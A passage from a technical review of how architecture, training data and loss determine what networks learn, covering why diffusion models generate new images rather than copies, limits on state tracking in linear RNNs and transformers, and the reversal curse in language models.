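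The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. With 3×3 patches and edges that wrap around, an image is locally consistent if every pixel has the majority color of the patch around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition. In an image 32 pixels wide, each of the 16 side-by-side pairs of columns can be black or white, so there are at least 2¹⁶ = 65,536 locally consistent images.

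### How well the theory predicts trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli started their formula and the trained networks from the same noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. The networks were of two convolutional types, a ResNet, which here is a short stack of convolutional layers with residual connections, and a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again. The datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and celebrity faces (CelebA). The table gives the median r² over 100 images, where 1 is a perfect match.

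| Training images | Network | Patch mosaic | Exact minimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| MNIST | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| FashionMNIST | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| CelebA | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net with self-attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

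The CIFAR-10 rows are the most informative. Pictures of clothing are less useful for this comparison because they look so alike that even copies match the U-Net's output fairly well. For the CelebA U-Net, a version of the formula that uses only patches from the same position scored higher, at 0.90. Eyes and mouths are always in roughly the same place in these photographs, and a U-Net can use that regularity.

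The theory also explains a familiar kind of error. Networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so whether a leg forms in one part of the image doesn't depend on how many are forming elsewhere.

The weaker fit in the last row is unsurprising, because self-attention lets every part of an image influence every other part. Many of the network's images looked like the patch mosaic reworked to contain a coherent object. Part of the drop may come from the method, since Kamb and Ganguli reused the ResNet's patch sizes for this network instead of fitting new ones.

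The theory's weak point is that it can't predict these patch sizes. Kamb and Ganguli chose the size that best matched each trained network at each noise level, and found that it shrank to 3×3 by the end of denoising. Their ResNet can use at most a 17×17 window of a 32×32 image at each step, so its architecture forces it to work locally. Their U-Net can use the whole image but still behaved locally, which its architecture alone doesn't explain.

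### Locality from the training images

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that the locality comes from the images. They measured sensitivity fields, which record how much an output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. A U-Net and a diffusion transformer, whose attention covers the whole image, had similar local fields after training on CIFAR-10. Both fields resembled that of the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser for the dataset. This filter depends only on how pixels vary together.

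A two-pixel example shows why such a filter is local. Suppose neighboring pixels each have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. With noise of variance 1, the best linear estimate of the first pixel is 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbor's. For two uncorrelated pixels, the weights would be 0.50 and 0. In ordinary photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones much less so, so the filter relies mostly on nearby pixels. If the noise variance falls to 0.01, the weights for the correlated pair become 0.95 and 0.04. The area the filter uses therefore shrinks as the noise falls, as the fitted patch sizes did.

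Lukoianov and colleagues then added a W shape in a random color to every CIFAR-10 image and trained a U-Net of the same design from scratch. At noise levels where the W stood out from the noise, its shape appeared in the sensitivity field, even though it stretches across much of the image. This is strong evidence that the data can override a U-Net's tendency toward locality. A ResNet with a 17×17 window could not learn to depend on pixels outside that window, whatever the data.

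They also replaced the fitted square patches in the patch-mosaic formula with regions calculated from the data, and dropped equivariance. This raised the average r² with a trained U-Net from 0.30 to 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.83 to 0.90 on faces. The Wiener filter alone scored 0.41 on CIFAR-10 and 0.82 on faces. A second U-Net trained from different initial weights scored 0.85 and 0.98, so the data-based formula still fails to account for a good deal of the trained U-Net's output.

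The 0.30 is far below the 0.90 that Kamb and Ganguli reported for their own formula on a CIFAR-10 U-Net. But the two papers used different U-Nets, ran different numbers of generation steps, and reported different averages (one means, the other medians), so comparisons within each paper are more reliable than comparisons between them.

This account explains the shape of the denoiser better than it explains why training doesn't lead to the copying formula, since that formula also depends only on the data. Lukoianov and colleagues point to gaps in the network's training inputs. At low noise levels, noisy versions of the training images stay close to the originals, so training almost never covers the space between them. For an input in that space, the copying formula returns the nearest training image, while a trained network mostly keeps the input's coarse structure and removes the noise. Since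 the loss hardly constrains the network in these gaps, its output there depends on inductive bias.

### Stopping before the copies appear

Training length can change the result even when the data, the loss and the network stay the same. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small grayscale images of faces and checked the generated images for copies throughout training. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

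With a network of four million parameters, image quality peaked after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copies appeared only later, after roughly 300 steps per training image, which works out to about 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and about 2.5 million for 8,192. Between the peak in quality and the start of copying, the network generates good new images. The training loss keeps falling after copying begins, so someone watching only the loss would see steady improvement.

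Larger training sets still delayed copying in proportion to their size when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole set in every update, so that the network had seen each image equally often by a given step whatever the set's size. The delay therefore isn't due only to how often the network sees each image. Their explanation is that the copying solution has a smooth part, which is close to the right answer for the whole population of faces, and a jagged part specific to the training images, and that networks learn smooth functions first. A simplified model with random first-layer weights, which they solved mathematically, has the same two time scales.

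Architecture still matters in this account. Doubling the width of the U-Net roughly halved the training time it needed to generate good images, and also the time before it began copying. If the training set is large enough relative to the network, the network cannot represent the copying solution, so even unlimited training would not produce copies. With a smaller training set, a U-Net can produce new images at first, but it will copy its training images if training continues long enough.

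### Small changes to one network

Levine and Weiss tested the architecture more directly. They trained U-Nets on the same 1,000 CelebA faces for 500 passes through the data and generated images from the same starting noise. Among other things, they varied the number of pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network. Each extra pooling layer widens the area of the input that an output pixel depends on.

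| U-Net variant | Generated faces |
|---|---|
| 4 pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| 3 pooling layers (default) | New and fairly realistic |
| 2 pooling layers | Badly distorted |
| Default with fewer channels | Blurred |
| Default with wrap-around edges | New, but ignoring where features belong |

Every row used the same data, so data statistics alone cannot explain the differences. Locality alone can't either, because the last three-pooling-layer variants produce images that look different from the default's, even though each output pixel depends on an area of the same size. Levine and Weiss conclude that novelty comes from an interaction between the architecture and the data, and that the images are good only when the two suit each other.

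The evidence is mostly visual. Every network also trained for the same length of time, but Bonnaire and colleagues found that wider U-Nets learn and copy sooner, so the narrow network's blurred faces may partly reflect slower learning. The default U-Net might also have started copying with more training.

Other comparisons have found much less difference between architectures. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) cites several studies in which separately trained networks produced nearly identical images from the same starting noise, even when they had different architectures or were trained on separate parts of one dataset. Training set size may explain why the results differ, since 1,000 faces constrain what a network learns much less than a full dataset does. Researchers also tend to compare designs that already work well, so they leave out variants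 like the U-Net with two pooling layers.

### Whether the explanations are compatible

The table lists what each group changed. None of them varied the loss while holding everything else fixed.

| Study | Changed | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Kamb and Ganguli | Dataset, ResNet or U-Net, treatment of image edges | Training length (300 passes) |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | Pixel correlations, with a U-Net; U-Net or transformer, on unedited images | Loss |
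| Bonnaire and colleagues | Number of images, training length, network width | U-Net design |
| Levine and Weiss | Pooling layers, channels, treatment of image edges | 1,000 images, training length (500 passes) |
| Marion and Wu | Number of images, network size, batch size, learning rate | U-Net design |

Most of the findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the problem. A large network usually doesn't reach the copying solution because training stops first. The data and the architecture affect which denoiser it has learned by then. Marion and Wu consider the first part largely settled, at least for large datasets, where copying would begin only after more training than anyone would pay for. They think the field should now study what networks learn before that point. In their runs on CIFAR-10, the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again,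 and they could not explain why.

The stronger claims do conflict. Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that locality is not due to the inductive bias of convolutional networks, while Kamb and Ganguli consider locality and equivariance sufficient to explain why purely convolutional models produce new images. The U-Net and the transformer have similar fields, which favors the data explanation for networks that can use the whole image. The architectural explanation is stronger for networks that can't, such as the small ResNet. It also extends beyond ordinary pixels. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives a similar patch-matching rule for models that work with discrete tokens, where the distance between two patches is the number of tokens that differ.

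The loss may encourage novelty during training, even though a model that minimized it exactly would only copy its training images. Marion and Wu describe theoretical work in which score matching itself favors the overall shape of the data over individual examples. Researchers could test whether the loss has this effect by training a U-Net and a transformer on the same images, with several denoising losses and for several lengths of time, and counting the copies in each case.

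## State tracking: computations that no loss can teach a given network

The small ResNet in the diffusion experiments could not use pixels outside its 17×17 window, no matter which images it was trained on. Some text-processing networks have a similarly firm limit on how well they can track a sequence of changes.

State tracking means working out the current state of something from a list of updates to it, such as where the pieces stand after a series of chess moves or what value a variable holds after some lines of code. The simplest case is parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Each 1 switches the state between odd and even, and each 0 leaves it unchanged.

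For some architectures, researchers have proved that no single set of weights can compute parity, or a harder task of the same kind, on strings of every length.

### Parity with a single number

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a stored state after each token. In a linear RNN, the update multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a term, and both can depend on the token but not on the state. This restriction lets hardware process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, which is difficult with older, nonlinear RNNs.

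The smallest version has a single number as its state and adds nothing:

s(t) = a(x) · s(t−1), with s(0) = 1,

where x is the token just read. To compute parity, set a(0) = 1 and a(1) = −1. Zeros then leave the state alone and ones flip its sign, so a negative state means an odd number of ones. The table traces the string 1, 0, 1, 1. Its last column uses a(1) = 0.5 instead, one of the values still available when a has to lie between 0 and 1.

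| Token read | Ones so far | State with a(1) = −1 | State with a(1) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.125 |

The second network can still succeed on a string this short, because a later layer could learn that 0.5 and 0.125 mean odd and that 0.25 means even. But in 32-bit arithmetic the state reaches exactly zero after 150 ones and stays there, whether the count is odd or even. Setting a(1) to a value such as 0.99 only delays the problem. If a(1) is 1, the ones don't change the state, and if it is 0, the state is the same after one 1 as after two.

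Addition doesn't solve this either. If each 1 adds 1 to the state, the state becomes a count, which eventually outgrows any fixed number of digits. Later layers would also have to learn a function that keeps switching between odd and even as the count rises. More generally, multiplying by a nonnegative number preserves order, so during a run of ones the state can only keep moving in one direction or settle, while parity requires it to alternate.

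### Doubling one term

In practice, a linear RNN's state is a grid of numbers, and the network updates it with a matrix instead of the single number *a*. Along some directions the matrix only scales the state. The scaling factors are the matrix's eigenvalues, and a negative eigenvalue reverses the state along its direction. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved that a linear RNN with finite precision and a fixed number of layers can compute parity for inputs of every length only if at least one of its matrices has a negative or non-real eigenvalue. Most linear RNNs in use at the time kept all their eigenvalues between 0 and 1.

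DeltaNet multiplies its state by the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and the network computes k, a vector of length 1, and β, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. The matrix's eigenvalues are 1 and 1 − β. Grazzi and colleagues replaced β with 2β, which lets the second eigenvalue range from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, without adding computation. In Mamba, whose matrices are diagonal, they replaced each diagonal entry s with 2s − 1.

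For example, if the state holds two numbers, with k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 1, the original matrix replaces both numbers with their average, so (7, 3) becomes (5, 5) and the order is lost. The modified matrix swaps the two numbers, giving (3, 7).

Grazzi and colleagues trained both versions on strings of 3 to 40 tokens and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. In the table, 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect. Each score is the best of three runs. The arithmetic task is to find the remainder when the value of an expression without brackets is divided by a fixed number.

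| Model | Eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| Transformer | (not applicable) | 0.022 | 0.031 |

The benefit was much less clear in ordinary language modeling. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and Mamba models with 370 million, on 100 billion tokens of web text. With the wider range, the largest DeltaNet's average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell from 53.1% to 52.4%. DeltaNet became better at predicting code and mathematics, while Mamba became worse.

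*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) points out that the proof of the parity theorem also assumes exact multiplication. The paper constructs a network with no negative eigenvalues that can tell even-length strings from odd-length ones, because rounding makes its state alternate.

Trained networks also did better than the theory predicts. The same paper tested Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet that can also let old information fade. After training on sequences of up to 256 updates, it could keep adding to variables in modular arithmetic over 64,000 updates, even with the narrow range. But when the updates included swapping variables, narrow-range models began to fail as soon as sequences were longer than those in training, while wide-range models began to fail at about ten times that length. So the parity result is a hard limit under exact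 arithmetic, but some networks may learn a way around it on real hardware.

### Why five objects are harder than a switch

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved a different limit for two state-space models, Mamba and an earlier linear RNN called S4. Like transformers, these networks can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, however long the input is. The circuit can get wider as the input grows, but only polynomially, and a gate can output 1 when at least a given number of its inputs are 1. Parity is in TC⁰ because one layer can count the ones and the next few can check whether the count is odd.

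A harder task is to find the final order of five balls in a row after a listed series of swaps, such as first and third, then third and fifth. Counting is no longer enough, because the result depends on the order of the swaps. Combining neighboring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for about a million. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of rounds, so it can't finish a long enough list this way. With four balls or fewer, the task reduces to counting problems like parity and stays in TC⁰. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed that following a chess game is as hard as the five-ball task if the notation gives only each move's starting and ending squares.

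The argument rests on several assumptions:

- No cleverer method solves the five-ball task in a fixed number of rounds. This is the conjecture that TC⁰ differs from a larger class, NC¹. It is widely believed but unproved.
- The number of layers stays fixed while the input can be of any length. For any given length, a deep enough transformer can do the task.
- The precision of the network's numbers grows at most with the logarithm of the input length.
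- The network answers in a single forward pass.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal then trained networks to track the arrangement of five objects, giving them the correct answer after every step, which makes the task as easy as possible to learn. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. An ordinary RNN and a modified S4 whose matrix depends on the current token needed only one layer at every length. On a second task with the same number of possible states, but inside TC⁰, transformers and Mamba still needed more layers for longer sequences. The researchers could not tell whether these networks were unable to represent a solution or only failed to learn one. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* later proved that an idealized transformer can represent every task of this second kind, which makes failure to learn a more likely explanation.

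Widening the eigenvalue range does not remove the limit for Mamba, because its matrices are diagonal and cannot move information from one part of the state to another. In experiments by Grazzi and colleagues, Mamba tracked five objects poorly with either range. When each token stood for at most one swap, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range fully learned the task, while a five-layer DeltaNet with the narrow range could track the objects only up to slightly beyond the training length.

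### Which models use the wider range

Several language models now combine attention with layers derived from DeltaNet. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet layers with the wider range. According to the paper, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear do not use the wider range.

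Moonshot's larger Kimi K3 probably doesn't either. It uses a layer called Kimi Delta Attention, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, and *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) calculates that this layer's eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 with its standard settings.

Other designs go further than the doubled β. A single DeltaNet matrix can perform one swap, but an arbitrary rearrangement of five objects can take four swaps. DeltaProduct (2025) multiplies several matrices for each token. *M²RNN* (2026) reports that this lets it track such rearrangements. *Complex KDA* (2026) widens two ranges in Kimi Delta Attention at once, which allows complex eigenvalues that act as rotations. Grazzi and colleagues had proved that counting in threes requires complex eigenvalues. A real eigenvalue can at best make the state alternate between two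 values, while a rotation by 120 degrees returns it to its starting point after three steps.

The narrow range does not by itself prevent a hybrid model from computing parity, since its attention layers might do so. But the range made a large difference when Merrill, Li and colleagues trained small hybrids to follow variables through lines of code. With the wider range, accuracy was nearly perfect at every length tested. With the narrow range, the hybrid got 36% right after 128 updates and a purely recurrent model got 22%, where guessing would give about 20%. The range did not affect how well the hybrid looked up a stored value, which doesn't involve tracking.

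These comparisons change the architecture and keep the objective the same, but most use training labels unlike those of a language model. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues used ordinary next-token prediction in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026). They trained networks with 280 million parameters on transcripts of Python sessions that shuffle five variables and occasionally print one. They tested a transformer, DeltaNet with the narrow range and DeltaNet with the wider range, and only the last learned reliably and kept working on longer sessions.

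In the successful network, one attention-like head in layer 12 did the tracking. When the researchers gradually restricted that head to the narrow range, accuracy fell sharply. Restricting any other head in the layer the same way made no difference. This is unusually direct evidence because the weights and training history stayed the same.

Even a network with the right architecture can fail to learn state tracking. On StateBench, the benchmark from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, the pretrained Olmo Hybrid did no better than guessing on tasks that involve swaps, at any length. Smaller networks of the same type learned such tasks when trained on them directly. Ordinary pretraining apparently rewards the computation too little, or includes too few clear examples of it, for a model to learn it, so the data and the objective also matter.

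### What a transformer can represent but rarely learns

Researchers have constructed transformer weights that compute parity, yet the transformer in the table above scored 0.022. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this gap using average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For a string of n bits, parity has an average sensitivity of n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. The average sensitivity is 1 for "what is the first bit?" and grows only with the square root of n for "are most bits 1?"

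When softmax attention averages over a thousand tokens, flipping one bit changes the average by roughly a thousandth. In parity, that flip must reverse the answer, so the transformer needs very large weights or must rely on layer normalization, which divides a token's internal numbers by their spread and so magnifies tiny differences when the spread is close to zero. Both methods also magnify small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that in any transformer computing parity, even a tiny random change to the weights significantly alters the answers once the input is long enough.

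Such solutions are isolated points among the possible weights, and gradient descent is unlikely to find them. If training ends slightly off the exact solution, the network can be right on short strings and wrong on long ones. In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, transformers trained on parity became steadily more fragile as the strings got longer. Those trained on the less sensitive functions were orders of magnitude less fragile, and their fragility hardly grew with length.

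The difficulty with parity is therefore what this report calls a preference, not a hard limit. Hahn and Rofin analyzed how outputs change around a solution, not how training proceeds. Their proof covers transformers in which every token can attend to every other, which most language models don't allow. They used squared error in all their training. A different loss might make the solution easier to find, but it would not make it less fragile, because the theorem concerns the network's outputs and not the loss.

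### Letting the model write its steps

All these limits apply only to a single forward pass. When a language model writes a token, that token becomes part of the input for the next pass. A 32-layer transformer that writes 100 tokens can therefore carry out up to 3,200 layers of computation in sequence, without any change to its architecture.

For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the model can write the parity so far after each bit: 1, 1, 0, 1. Each written bit depends only on the previous written bit and the next bit of the string. Hahn and Rofin proved that, for any task of tracking a finite number of states, the sensitivity of each written step stays below a fixed bound regardless of input length. When they trained a transformer to write out the running parity, its solutions remained robust even at a length of around 300. The five-ball task becomes manageable in the same way, since the model can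 write down the arrangement after each swap. An overseer may also be able to read these written arrangements.

Training a model to write out intermediate states doesn't change its architecture, but the training examples have to contain those states, and the model has to generate them one at a time when it answers. Siems and colleagues showed how much a transformer depends on such information when they fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on Python sessions of 64 commands. The model could follow simple swaps when the session printed part of the state after every command, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the printouts became less frequent.

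Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee success on long inputs, where a single mistake can make every later step wrong. StateBench also tested four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. All four did well when each update simply gave a variable a new value. When updates depended on earlier values, their accuracy fell to chance as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

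## Reversed facts: why learning "A is B" may not teach "B is A"

A language model can learn from a sentence that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, yet fail to answer "Who was the first woman in space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. The failure differs from the limits on state tracking because the same networks can learn both directions if their training text contains both.

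### The original test and newer models

Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities so that no model could have read about them. One group of sentences gave the name first and then a description, such as the title of a film the person had directed. Another group gave the description first. Each group had 30 facts, and each fact was worded 30 ways.

After fine-tuning on these sentences, the largest GPT-3 model correctly answered 50.0% of questions about the name-first facts when the question supplied the name, and 0.0% when it supplied the description. For the description-first facts, accuracy was 96.7% in the trained order and 0.1% in reverse. The model did not give the correct name a higher probability than a random one. More data, other model sizes and extra facts shown in both orders did not help. But models could reverse a fact in the prompt, so the problem affects only facts stored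 in the weights.

GPT-4 had a similar gap on facts about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

Newer models do better on real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it in its original context. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the article, and 74% when the question reversed it. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, which Calderon and colleagues take as evidence that models store the association but cannot always recall it. But multiple choice puts the answer in the prompt, so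 a model could also succeed by checking each option in the direction it learned.

The training data may also partly explain these results. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that the internet probably contains most common facts in both orders. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 4B, on sentences that always name the parent before the child. It answered 99.0% of questions correctly in the trained order but still only 3.0% in reverse.

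### What left-to-right prediction leaves untrained

GPT and Qwen are autoregressive models (next-token predictors) with causal attention, which excludes later tokens. For a text made up of just two tokens, A and then B, the training loss is

−log p(A) − log p(B | A),

where p(B | A) is the probability the model gives to B after reading A. The reversed question depends on p(A | B). In probability theory, p(A) · p(B | A) = p(B) · p(A | B), so the forward probabilities determine the reverse one. But the network computes p(A | B) in a separate forward pass with B as the input, and no term in the loss trains that computation.

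In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) generalize this point. A text can be predicted in many orders, and a model that has learned one order may do badly on another. They trained networks on made-up pairs of keys and values, then asked for the key given the value. Networks trained on next-token prediction scored 0% on this reversed task, while those trained to fill in randomly masked tokens scored 100% if the share of masked tokens varied between 0% and 100%. With a fixed share, accuracy was only 22%, partly because the mask often hid just part of a name and left the rest visible. The advantage was smaller on reversed questions about Wikipedia articles, where networks trained with varied masking scored 7.9% and those trained on next-token prediction scored 4.3%.

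In the main experiments, each objective had its own architecture. Kitouni and colleagues report consistent results when they used one architecture for all the objectives, but give no figures. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for GLM, a model that supports both next-token prediction and filling in blanks. After fine-tuning on name-first facts, the two-billion-parameter version scored 0% in reverse with next-token prediction and 88% with the fill-in-the-blank objective. The fill-in-the-blank objective also lets the model use text on both sides of the blank, so this comparison changes the attention pattern along with the loss.

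The main obstacle to reversing a fact is the order of the names, rather than a failure to understand how relations such as "father" and "son" correspond. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* with small GPT-2-style networks. After training on "A is the father of B", the networks could answer "Who is the son of A?", which changes the relation but keeps A before B. They did far worse on "Who is the father of B?", where the relation is the same but B comes first.

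Mathematical analyses of simplified causal transformers support this. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) analyzes the maximum-margin solution, the kind that gradient descent tended toward in the linear networks at the start of this report. When the training data contain only forward facts, this solution leaves the weights for the reverse direction at zero. Weights that encode both directions exist, so this is a bias rather than a hard limit. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) found the reversal curse in experiments with different numbers of layers, vocabulary sizes and position encodings.

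### Why masking does not fully explain the difference

Masked diffusion language models are much less prone to the reversal curse. They are trained to restore randomly hidden tokens. They use full attention, so they can use the text on both sides of a hidden token to predict it. To write an answer, the model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps.

The usual explanation is that masking trains the reverse direction. If training hides A in the sentence "A is B", the model has to predict A from "? is B". Jeon and colleagues point out that the reversed question, "B is ?", puts B to the left of the gap, whereas the training example puts it to the right. If B never appeared on the left in training, the objective alone doesn't explain why the model should recover A when B is on the left.

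Their answer comes from a one-layer model. To predict a hidden token, the model gives every possible answer a score. The score for A is

Σₖ αₖ · Y(A, xₖ),

where xₖ is the token at position k, αₖ is the attention the gap pays to that position, and Y(A, xₖ) is how strongly that token counts as evidence for A. Y is the product of three weight matrices, which turn a token into a vector, the vector into an attention value, and the value into output scores. B therefore contributes α · Y(A, B) to the score for A.

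Many current models use a relative position encoding, which changes the attention scores but not the values. Y(A, B) is then the same whether B is to the left or right of the gap, and only α differs.

For the training example "? is B", the slope of the loss with respect to Y(A, B) is −α(1 − p(A)). This is always negative, so gradient descent raises Y(A, B). It also lowers Y(C, B) for every wrong answer C. The slopes for the reversed question have the same signs, so a small enough gradient descent step on these stored values reduces both the forward and reverse losses.

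Suppose the possible answers are A, C and D, and only B provides evidence about them. The stored values start at zero, so each answer has a probability of one third. The attention weight from the gap to B is 0.6 in the training example and 0.3 in the reversed question. One large training step, with a learning rate of 5, raises Y(A, B) to 2 and lowers Y(C, B) and Y(D, B) to −1.

| Model and question | Probability of A before | Probability of A after |
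|---|---|---|
| Masked model, "? is B" | 33% | 75% |
| Masked model, "B is ?" | 33% | 55% |
| Causal model, "B is ?" | 33% | 33% |

The causal model learns to predict B from A, which changes Y(B, A) but not Y(A, B), so it does not get better at predicting A from B. Jeon and colleagues proved that for a two-token text, the probability of the forward answer approaches 1 while the probability of the reverse answer stays at chance.

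### When the gap can still find B

The stored evidence helps only if the gap also attends to B in the reversed question. Jeon and colleagues studied this for rotary encoding, the most common relative position encoding. Rotary encoding splits the query and the key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the distance between the tokens. Some pairs rotate faster than others. Moving B from one side of the gap to the other reverses the direction of rotation.

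If B is Δ positions away in both cases, the expected correlation between the forward and reverse attention scores is at least the average of cos(2Δθ) over all pairs, where θ is a pair's rotation per position. Many pairs rotate so slowly that their cosine stays close to 1. With standard rotation speeds, the bound never falls below 0.337 for distances up to 50 tokens.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

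- The numbers in the gap's query follow a normal distribution with equal variance, and the pairs in B's key vary independently and by the same total amount. This gives every rotation speed equal weight in the average.
- Within each pair, the key varies at least as much along the query's direction as at right angles to it. If it varied mostly at right angles, the forward and reverse scores could move in opposite directions.
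- B is equally far from the gap in both cases. This makes the formula simple, and numerical estimates for unequal distances were also positive.

Jeon and colleagues describe the assumptions about variance as an idealization that hasn't been established for real models. A positive correlation doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because softmax makes B compete with other tokens for attention. The result about the slopes covers only the stored values and very small steps, while real training changes all the weights at once.

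### Tests in small and large models

To test the theory, Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer networks on sequences in which a lowercase letter always appeared somewhere before its uppercase partner, with filler in the other positions. On reversed sequences of 10 to 40 tokens, the masked diffusion model recovered the lowercase letter 34% to 56% of the time. A causal model scored 0% at every length, although both models were at least 96% accurate in the trained order.

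They then changed only the masked model's position encoding. Learned absolute encoding adds a position vector to each token before the network computes that token's value, so the evidence B provides depends on B's position. ALiBi, another relative encoding, only adds a distance-based constant to each attention score, so the forward and reverse scores are perfectly correlated.

| Position encoding | Reverse accuracy, 10 tokens | Reverse accuracy, 20 tokens |
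|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| Rotary | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.8% | 99.5% |

Accuracy in the trained order was above 97% in every case. This is the strongest evidence that architecture matters here, because the objective, data and model size were the same throughout. ALiBi isn't necessarily a better encoding in general, since a model that ignores order too readily could also reverse statements that are true in only one direction.

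In the larger comparison, Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and three autoregressive models on facts stated in only one order. The facts came from T-REx, a collection that covers many kinds of relations.

| Model | Parent-first facts, reversed | Child-first facts, reversed | T-REx, reversed | T-REx, trained order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% | 92.3% |
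| Dream-7B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% | 87.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 89.8% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Dream's training started from the weights of an autoregressive model, which may explain its weaker result on T-REx. In both diffusion models, forward and reverse attention scores were positively correlated, and the probability of the reverse answer rose during forward-only training. Both findings fit the theory, but nobody changed the large models' position encoding to test whether the advantage disappeared.

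### Separating the objective, the attention and the data

LLaDA and Qwen differ in both their objective and their attention pattern, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Changing the training data can also remove the reversal curse, even when the objective and attention pattern stay the same. Golovneva and colleagues kept causal attention and next-token prediction, but added a second copy of every text with its word order reversed and its names intact. For example, a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth that ends with his mother's name also appears in reverse, starting with her name.

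On a task with made-up names, this raised reverse accuracy from 0% to 100%. Also reversing the words within names worked for two-word names (95.8%) but not for five-word names (2.0%), because the model learned the names backward. The benefit was much smaller when Golovneva and colleagues pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models on ordinary text. With the same amount of computing, the share of celebrities the model could name from a parent rose from 0.9% to 3.6%.

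Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, come closest to separating the effect of attention from that of the objective. They trained models with full attention to restore masked tokens, and causal models on texts preceded by a masked copy, as in "? is B. A is B", with ordinary next-token prediction on the second part. They also tried each method without ever masking A. The table gives reverse accuracy on three sets of facts.

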